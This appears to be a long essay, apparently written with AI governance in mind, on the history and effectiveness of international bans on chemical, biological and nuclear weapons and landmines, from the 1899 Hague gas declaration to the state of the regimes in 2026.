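In the 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the states that joined agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Like the balloon ban, it applied only among its parties and lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined the war. Nobody had yet developed a gas shell, and Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. The United States rejected it. Britain joined only in August 1907, according to letters published by its foreign ministry, the FCDO (1907).

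Early attempts to use gas in the First World War failed. Scharre and Lamberth describe French grenades whose tear gas dispersed uselessly in the open, 3,000 German shells whose irritant the British did not notice, and 18,000 German tear gas shells that had no effect in the Russian cold. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 men and the rest fled, but Germany had too few reserves ready to exploit the gap.

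Britain and France protested that Germany had broken the declaration. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles and that it had used none. In the House of Commons that May, the minister Harold Tennant conceded Germany's point about the wording but said the declaration's purpose was obviously to prevent the use of gas, however an army released it (Hansard (1915)).

On the wording alone, Germany was right about the cylinders. It had a weaker case for its earlier shells. Those of October 1914 also contained shrapnel, though, so gas was arguably not their "sole object". But the Hague rules of 1907 separately forbade poison and poisoned weapons, and chlorine could easily count as poison.

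The loophole probably did not cause the attack. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes the cylinders as a new delivery method that Germany tried after its shells had failed. *Persistent Fire* quotes the German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, who later explained that ordinary weapons "often failed completely" against trenches. A better-drafted declaration would have removed Germany's excuse, but Falkenhayn would still have wanted a way through the trenches.

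Britain released its own chlorine at Loos in September. Some of it drifted back, injuring more than 2,600 British soldiers in three days and killing seven. Both sides soon moved on to gas shells, which the declaration clearly forbade. Under its own terms, the declaration stopped applying in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States entered the war.

Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1 per cent of all its dead, and that armies fired 66 million gas shells. That is more than 700 shells for each gas death, even if shells caused all of them. Gas injured many more people than it killed, but masks improved quickly, and no gas attack decided the war.

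### A promise not to use gas first

Gas became more notorious after the war than its death toll would suggest. Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to chemical firms that wanted protective tariffs and to military gas departments that wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what future gases could do, and opponents of gas repeated the same frightening forecasts. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, got a complete ban adopted, although a committee of experts had advised restricting gas only in the ways that explosives were restricted. The treaty containing the ban also had rules on submarines, and France refused to ratify it because of them.

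*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces the ban that took effect to a conference on the arms trade, where the United States proposed forbidding exports of poison gas. Delegates objected that countries with large chemical industries could still make gas, while countries without them would have none. They also had trouble distinguishing war gases from industrial chemicals. Most concluded that a trade ban was worth little unless states also gave up using gas, so the conference dropped the export rule and wrote a separate ban on use. The ban also covered "bacteriological methods of warfare" at Poland's request.

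The preamble to the Geneva Protocol of June 1925 says that civilised opinion has "justly condemned" gas and that most powers have already banned it by treaty (*1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, 1925). But the conference's own lawyers had failed to agree that international law prohibited gas. Price and Tannenwald think the claim helped, because delegates found it easier to reaffirm an old rule than to create a new one.

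The Protocol bound its parties only towards each other, and many added reservations. According to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*, Britain and the Soviet Union both reserved the right to ignore the Protocol if an enemy or its allies broke it. The United States joined only in 1975 and reserved this right for chemical weapons alone, giving up retaliation with biological weapons. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains that the reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use the weapons first. States could still develop and stockpile them, and there was no verification.

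The law therefore depended on reciprocity, so it gave little protection to a country that had no gas. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopian soldiers and civilians from December 1935, although both countries were parties to the treaty. The Italians argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, failed to impose effective sanctions, and Italy won the war in May 1936.

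Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and used gas in China from 1937. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army in southern China use it. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff expressly forbade them to use gas. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) suggests that the high command feared retaliation from Western countries. Japan also attacked Chinese cities with plague, and after the war American officials protected the scientists responsible in exchange for their data. The Tokyo war crimes trial dropped China's charges about chemical and biological weapons.

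### Why the main powers held back

Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tonnes of mustard gas during the Second World War. Germany had also developed nerve agents, which its enemies lacked. It murdered Jews and other victims in gas chambers, so its leaders had no moral objection to killing people with gas. Yet armies in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield, apart from a few small incidents in Poland that may have been accidents.

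One explanation is that gas was not worth using. In the blog essay *Collections*, military historian Bret Devereaux (2020) points out that a mask and suit protect a soldier from gas for about $500, while nothing he can wear will stop a large bomb. Gas also contaminates the ground an attacker wants to cross, which is a serious drawback for an army that relies on speed. Devereaux doubts that Stalin would have refrained from using gas on the Germans outside Moscow if he had thought it could win the war.

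Commanders still saw uses for gas, however. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, mainly against ports the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers would have no protection. Price and Tannenwald add that military establishments often judged gas favourably, and that it would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. The low military value of gas explains why countries lost little by not using it, but it does not explain why they refrained almost completely.

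Fear of retaliation explains more. The following table compares five cases.

| Attacker and target | Could the target retaliate with gas? | Were the target's troops well protected? | Did the attacker use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France, 1915 | Not at first | No | Yes |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | No | Yes |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | No | No | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
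| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly | Partly | No |

In the first three cases, attackers used gas on people who could neither retaliate in kind nor protect themselves. Germany did not use it on Britain, which could do both. This pattern fits both explanations, because countries that could make gas could usually also afford masks. Japan's contrasting orders favour the retaliation explanation, since the main change between 1940 and 1941 was the enemy Japan might face. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states also supports it. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Morrow found that when one side broke a law of war, the other almost always did too.

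The third explanation is a taboo, a shared belief that gas is unacceptable however useful it is in war. Richard Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, is its best-known advocate. He and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas but not the bombing of cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships, where the enemy could also strike back. They answer that decades of condemnation had set gas apart. Armies never accepted it as an ordinary weapon, so they gave it low priority and were badly prepared to use it when war came. On this view, the taboo helped cause the unpreparedness that other historians treat as a separate explanation.

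A simpler answer is that a complete ban on gas is easier to keep than a partial ban on bombing. Bomber crews could break their limits by accident, but an army can hardly release gas on a large scale without meaning to. One serious accident happened in December 1943, when German aircraft sank an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side treated the incident as the start of gas warfare. The Protocol may have helped by giving enemies an obvious limit to observe, even if they felt no horror at breaking it.

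The best evidence for the taboo is American restraint in the Pacific, where President Roosevelt strongly opposed using gas and Japan could do little to retaliate. But the army could clear caves with flamethrowers instead, and American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan, which became unnecessary when Japan surrendered. Price himself thinks luck played a large part in preserving the taboo, because the circumstances in which governments had planned to use gas never arose. Restraint about gas also did not spare Japan from mass killing by other means, since American aircraft burned its cities with incendiary bombs.

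Statistical research has not settled the argument. One analysis of twentieth-century wars found that norms explained non-use better than deterrence did. Allison and Herzog (2019) replied in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* that the analysis had presented some data inaccurately and that factors other than norms might explain its result.

Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason the European powers held back, and the low military value of gas made restraint easier. The taboo against gas is harder to measure, but it grew stronger after 1945, partly because people took the wartime restraint as proof that civilised countries did not use gas.

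### Iraq and the convention of 1993

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. In March 1988 it also gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. United Nations experts confirmed that Iraq was using gas on Iranians, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions for it.

Gas gave Iraq an advantage in its war with Iran, because the two armies fought much of the war from fixed positions and many Iranian soldiers had poor protection. Devereaux's argument that gas is of little use applies mainly to rich armies that move quickly and train their soldiers well. In 1991 Iraq faced a much stronger American-led coalition and did not use gas, although an American intelligence officer had expected a chemical war "probably from the very first hour".

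Price and Tannenwald see signs of the taboo even in Iraq's excuses. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shellfire. Until the last year of its war, Iraq denied using gas, and then it said that it supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. This suggests that Iraq expected open use of gas to have bad consequences for it, but it is weak evidence of conscience, since a government that hides what it is doing may only fear punishment.

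The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It is a possession ban as well as a use ban, and its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. An enemy's breach does not release them, as it did under the Protocol. The convention works in three stages:

1. Each party declares its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and civilian plants that handle certain dangerous chemicals.
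2. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the destruction of the weapons. They also make routine visits to the civilian plants.
3. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the legality of a dual-use chemical depends on its purpose. A town can keep chlorine to treat its water, but an army that puts the same chlorine in a bomb has made a chemical weapon.

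Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Of the bans covered so far, the chemical weapons ban has done the most to remove weapons that states already had. The United States and Russia gave up enormous arsenals, although they had nuclear weapons and did not need gas to deter each other.

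### Syria and the recent breaches

Declared stockpiles include only the weapons governments admit to having. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Syria’s Use of Chemical Weapons Demands Further U.S. Action*, the US director of national intelligence told Congress in January 2019 that Syria had repeatedly used chlorine and sarin.

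International investigators blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack within about six months. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The OPCW's members created a new team to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Davenport notes in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* that no state has used a challenge inspection, the convention's most powerful tool.

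CSIS's *Restoring Restraint* counts more than 200 recent chemical attacks and finds that those responsible have faced little or no punishment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the norm against chemical weapons has always protected some people better than others, and that attackers have used gas more often on civilians outside the West. The cases of Ethiopia, China, Iran and Syria support this, though the victims there also tended to lack masks and gas of their own.

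Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, which gave inspectors a chance to learn what it had hidden. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than a hundred sites in Syria might have been part of its chemical weapons programme, several times as many as Assad had declared. The new government promised to cooperate.

OPCW laboratories found the riot control agent CS in samples from the front in Ukraine, most recently in June 2025. Police may use CS, but the convention forbids it in war. The next month, Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported that Russian troops were regularly using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with a toxin found in South American frogs.

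The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) attributes the weakening of the ban to uneven enforcement. The ban has weakened, but the use of chemical weapons is still small by historical standards. Armies fired 66 million gas shells in the four years of the First World War. In Ukraine, two large industrial armies have fought for years from trenches, the conditions in which gas once seemed most promising, without using it on a comparable scale.

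### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

States banned the possession of biological weapons two decades before they did the same for chemical weapons. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His government thought germ weapons had little military use, and it already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents except for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research.

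The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Britain, which had proposed it, did not think verification was technically possible, and the United States had less reason to insist on verification after unilaterally giving up its own biological weapons. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention, was building the largest biological weapons programme in history while the treaty was coming into force. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, under the cover of making civilian medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Its secrecy depended on dual-use equipment, since a fermenter that grows bacteria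 for a vaccine can also grow them for a bomb.

In early April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. American officials said in 1980 that they suspected a leak from a military laboratory. But the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for some years.

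The truth came out through several routes:

- Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. These showed damage in the victims' chests, which suggested that they had inhaled the anthrax rather than eaten it.
- Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the wider programme. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.
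- In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.
- Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and mapped where the victims had been. On Monday 2 April 1979, most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that began at the military laboratory. Animals had died further out along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on the Monday, and the map left little room for the story about meat.

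It therefore took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet Union to get an official admission of the leak, which had killed dozens of people in a large city. If the laboratory had been safer, the programme might have stayed secret for longer. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, but Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### Comparing the two conventions

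The obvious conclusion is that inspections make the difference.

| | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many states do not submit | Compulsory, for weapons and some civilian plants |
| Inspections | None | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections on request |
| Largest known breach by a party | The Soviet programme | Syria's hidden weapons and repeated attacks |
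| How the breach came to light | Mostly through defectors, a leak and a change of government | Mostly through attacks, samples and checks on Syria's declarations |

Two treaties are too few to prove this, and they differ in much more than inspections. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological convention during the Cold War. Most states joined the chemical convention after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States were already disarming. Syria cheated despite the inspectors, though they found gaps in its declarations that would probably have gone unnoticed without them.

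In 1972 the Soviet government was refusing intrusive inspections of its weapons, and it would probably have refused to sign a biological treaty that required them. The realistic alternative to a treaty without inspections may have been no possession ban at all. In that case the Soviet programme might have been just as large, and other governments would have had less reason to forgo biological weapons.

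Through the 1990s, states negotiated an agreement to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspections would miss cheating and expose its drug companies' secrets. The first objection has some force. Inspectors can count gas shells or weigh uranium, but a state can keep a few vials of a biological agent in a freezer and grow more when it needs them.

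Iraq's experience after the Gulf War suggests that determined inspectors can still find a hidden biological weapons programme. Iraq accepted United Nations inspectors with powers far beyond those in either convention, but only because it had just lost the war. They traced tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not account for. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

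## Nuclear weapons: failed abolition and limited spread

Unlike a biological weapon, a nuclear weapon needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and fairly difficult to hide, so inspectors have something to look for. This has helped governments limit how many countries have nuclear weapons, but every attempt to prevent or abolish the weapons themselves has failed.

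### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps fast enough for a bomb. The historian Spencer Weart writes that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was uniquely prepared for this news because he had been working on the idea of a chain reaction for more than five years.

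On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist. He suggested that if uranium released neutrons, physicists in Britain, France and the United States should discuss it only in private. This would have been a voluntary ban on publication, with no limit on research. By March, teams in New York and Paris had found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and the French team published its result.

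Szilard and his allies then tried to stop further publication. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a single letter published in an American journal. His team replied by telegram that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported similar work. Joliot-Curie was also competing with the Americans for credit and could not know whether every other laboratory would stay silent. The effort largely collapsed after his refusal, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Joliot-Curie's team published a fuller result in April, and within days German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

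American physicists began to withhold papers on fission in 1940, when much of Europe was at war. One of these papers showed that pure graphite could slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy may therefore have slowed the German programme. But it also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

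*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the researcher Katja Grace found at best limited or ambiguous success in Szilard's efforts to reduce the danger, though his campaign probably contributed to the later censorship. The 1939 plan needed every leading laboratory to agree, so one refusal was enough to end it.

### The Baruch Plan

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, its government considered giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. The authority would supply countries with fuel for power stations, and license and inspect the less dangerous facilities that they ran themselves.

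The committee did not think inspection alone would work. If countries could run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to determine whether each plant was being used to make fuel or to prepare for a bomb. If an international authority owned all the plants, any national enrichment plant would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not be far ahead of its rivals.

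The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered five days later with a rival plan.

| Issue | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An international authority owns the dangerous plants and searches freely for secret ones | Governments keep their own plants; from 1947, Moscow offered periodic inspections of them |
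| Veto | No country can veto the punishment of a violator | The great powers keep their veto in the Security Council |
| Timing | The United States gives up its bombs only after the controls are working | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each plan put the larger risk on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no means of finding out whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even if both sides had made their concessions at the same time, the result would have been unequal, because American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb.

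In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Studies that Hatz reviews attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance, and to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made agreement harder, but the original committee's version would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and either version would have required him to stop it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a more hopeful reading, that a shocking new technology can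 make radical proposals politically possible, though support for them can be fleeting.

### The 2017 prohibition treaty

Seventy years later, most of the world's governments returned to the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use them. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties.

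None of the countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did almost all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection. South Africa and Kazakhstan joined, but both had got rid of their weapons in the 1990s. The treaty has therefore not removed any warheads, and it has so far failed by Crootof's standard that a ban needs the states that make or use the weapon. Its supporters hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as happened with gas, although the governments that condemned gas in 1925 included several that had used it.

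### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, seven or eight had built at least one nuclear device. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

As a presidential candidate in 1960, Kennedy said there were signs that ten, fifteen or twenty countries would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people often credit with the difference, did not open for signature until 1968. Kennedy was partly describing how many countries would be able to build a bomb, and many of them chose not to build one.

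The pace of spread is a better comparison, and it slowed after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Six countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1970, counting Israel from about 1967, or about one every four years. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them in the 56 years since, or one every fourteen years. South Africa then dismantled its six bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

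### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep nuclear weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

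The bargain is unequal, yet the treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). One reason is that a country without nuclear weapons gains a lot if its neighbours don't have them either. By the 1960s the superpowers also both preferred a world with few nuclear powers, a common interest they had lacked in 1946. Each could by then destroy the other, so neither was giving up a chance of dominance.

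Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether members without nuclear weapons keep their promise:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it.
2. Inspectors measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it.
3. They compare the amounts with the country's records and look for anything missing.
4. If they find a breach, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

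For its first two decades, this system mostly covered material that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret bomb programme. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples, but members can decline it.

### The material bottleneck

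The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Two materials can be used, and producing either one normally takes a large industrial effort.

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only about seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't serve as the explosive. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The table follows a thousand atoms of natural uranium and assumes for simplicity that the plant loses none of the uranium-235.

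| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms remaining | Atoms removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fuel for a power reactor | 4.5% | 156 | 844 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | 12 | 988 |
| Weapons-grade uranium | 90% | 8 | 992 |

Producing reactor fuel takes more than half the work of enriching uranium for a bomb, and reaching 60 per cent enrichment takes nearly all of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, even though the same technology can produce material for weapons.

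The other material is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. To extract it, workers must dissolve intensely radioactive used fuel behind heavy shielding. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then agreed on common export controls, so that buyers could not turn to the seller with the loosest rules.

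Enriched uranium has become easier to produce over time. Centrifuge plants are smaller than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and use far less power, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, controlling this scarce material has worked well enough that some researchers propose similar controls on advanced AI chips.

### Treaty, alliances, pressure or cost

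Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that the treaty works, because countries that did not want nuclear weapons gave up little by joining. Obedience to crossbow bans by people who had no crossbows was weak evidence for the same reason. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want nuclear weapons, never joined. The record of members that secretly worked on nuclear weapons is better evidence. These members include Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and, according to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran until 2003. Only North Korea is known to have built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, three years before its first test.

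The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one of the reasons that Iraq, Libya and Syria did not get nuclear weapons. War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, Libya gave up its own after years of sanctions, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The treaty contributed by making these programmes illegal. Without it, sanctions would have been harder to organise, because a country building a bomb would have been doing what the great powers had already done.

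Alliances are probably the best explanation for restraint among rich countries. West Germany and Japan could have made nuclear weapons, but they had American protection and good reason not to endanger it. The United States also used its protection as leverage to press South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning their programmes. Sweden, which had no such alliance, gave up a serious programme in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. But cost can't be decisive in general, since North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries.

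Argentina and Brazil fit none of these explanations neatly. They ended their rivalry and set up inspections of each other's nuclear plants in 1991, several years before either joined the treaty. South Africa also dismantled its bombs before joining. Joining the treaty confirmed decisions that these governments had already made for other reasons, and may have made them harder to reverse.

Alliances and pressure therefore probably did more than the treaty to keep the number of nuclear powers low. They would have worked less well without inspections, because allies would have known less about each other's programmes and suspicious neighbours might have built bombs as a precaution.

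### The regime in 2026

Both sides of the treaty's bargain are under strain. The United States and Russia cut their stockpiles deeply after the Cold War through a series of agreements (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*). The last of these, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, though American officials judged that it roughly kept to the limits. In 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but President Trump did not accept, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

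For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the US and Russian strategic arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed forces by fully loading every missile and bomber, but considers this highly unlikely. China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020 to just over 600 warheads, according to NTI. The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that they have not begun negotiations.

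The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a closing document for the third consecutive time. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The failure left members' legal obligations unchanged, but it gave countries without nuclear weapons another reason to doubt that they will get what the treaty promised them in return for forgoing those weapons.

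Iran is the more urgent problem. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the new plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

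The IAEA has also been unable to check on 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which could be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's rough measure of 25 kilograms each. In November 2026 Iran said that talks on inspections could not proceed under American threats of attack, as reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Members of its parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

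Other governments could draw the dangerous conclusion that nuclear weapons would protect them better than membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran was a member without nuclear weapons when two nuclear-armed countries bombed it, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty and built its own. But Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need, and a country that stays well below that level gives its enemies much less reason to attack.

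### Which tests the regime passes

The efforts against nuclear weapons clearly failed to keep the technology from appearing. Szilard's campaign did not prevent the first bomb, and neither the Baruch Plan nor the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons eliminated any existing weapons.

The non-proliferation treaty, with its inspections and export controls, has delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. Dozens of countries could probably have built them by now but have not, and several that tried took longer or gave up. These measures are only part of the reason, but the inspections and export controls made nuclear material harder to get and secret work more likely to be discovered.

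It is harder to judge whether the treaty has prevented the use of nuclear weapons. No country has exploded one in war since 1945, but the treaty does not forbid its five nuclear powers to do so. Fear of retaliation and a taboo like the one against gas probably explain more of this restraint than the treaty does. Limiting the number of countries that could start a nuclear war has presumably helped.

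The regime probably passes on harm, because a single nuclear war could kill more people than all the efforts to prevent one. The deaths caused by those efforts should still be counted. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that no longer existed, and the war killed well over a hundred thousand people.

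## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

The campaign against landmines produced a complete ban in 1997 without waiting for the countries with the largest armies, and hoped to shame them into following it. The campaigners behind the 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty borrowed this method. Armies had relied on landmines for decades before the ban, and on cluster munitions before states banned those in 2008. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army is known to have used them in war.

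### The Ottawa Convention

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. It injures soldiers and farmers, sometimes decades after a war has ended. A 1980 convention led to some limits on how armies laid mines, but its members could tighten the rules only by consensus, so countries that relied on mines could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed this process. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he gave governments fourteen months to agree on a complete ban and sign it in Ottawa. Representatives of 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

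Members of the Ottawa Convention may never use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They may keep mines designed to be set off by vehicles and mines that a soldier detonates by remote control.

The convention has no inspectors. A network of charities monitors it instead, mostly from public information, and publishes a yearly report. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 166 members and 31 countries outside the convention, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and both Koreas.

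### Stockpiles, trade and casualties

The convention has had its clearest effect on stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about forty have stopped. Open international trade has almost disappeared, although Iran recently advertised mines for export and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

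Clearing mined land has taken longer than planned under the convention. Global Rift reports that 99 countries had mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024. Of the 32 members that still have a deadline, 26 have been working on clearance for at least twenty years.

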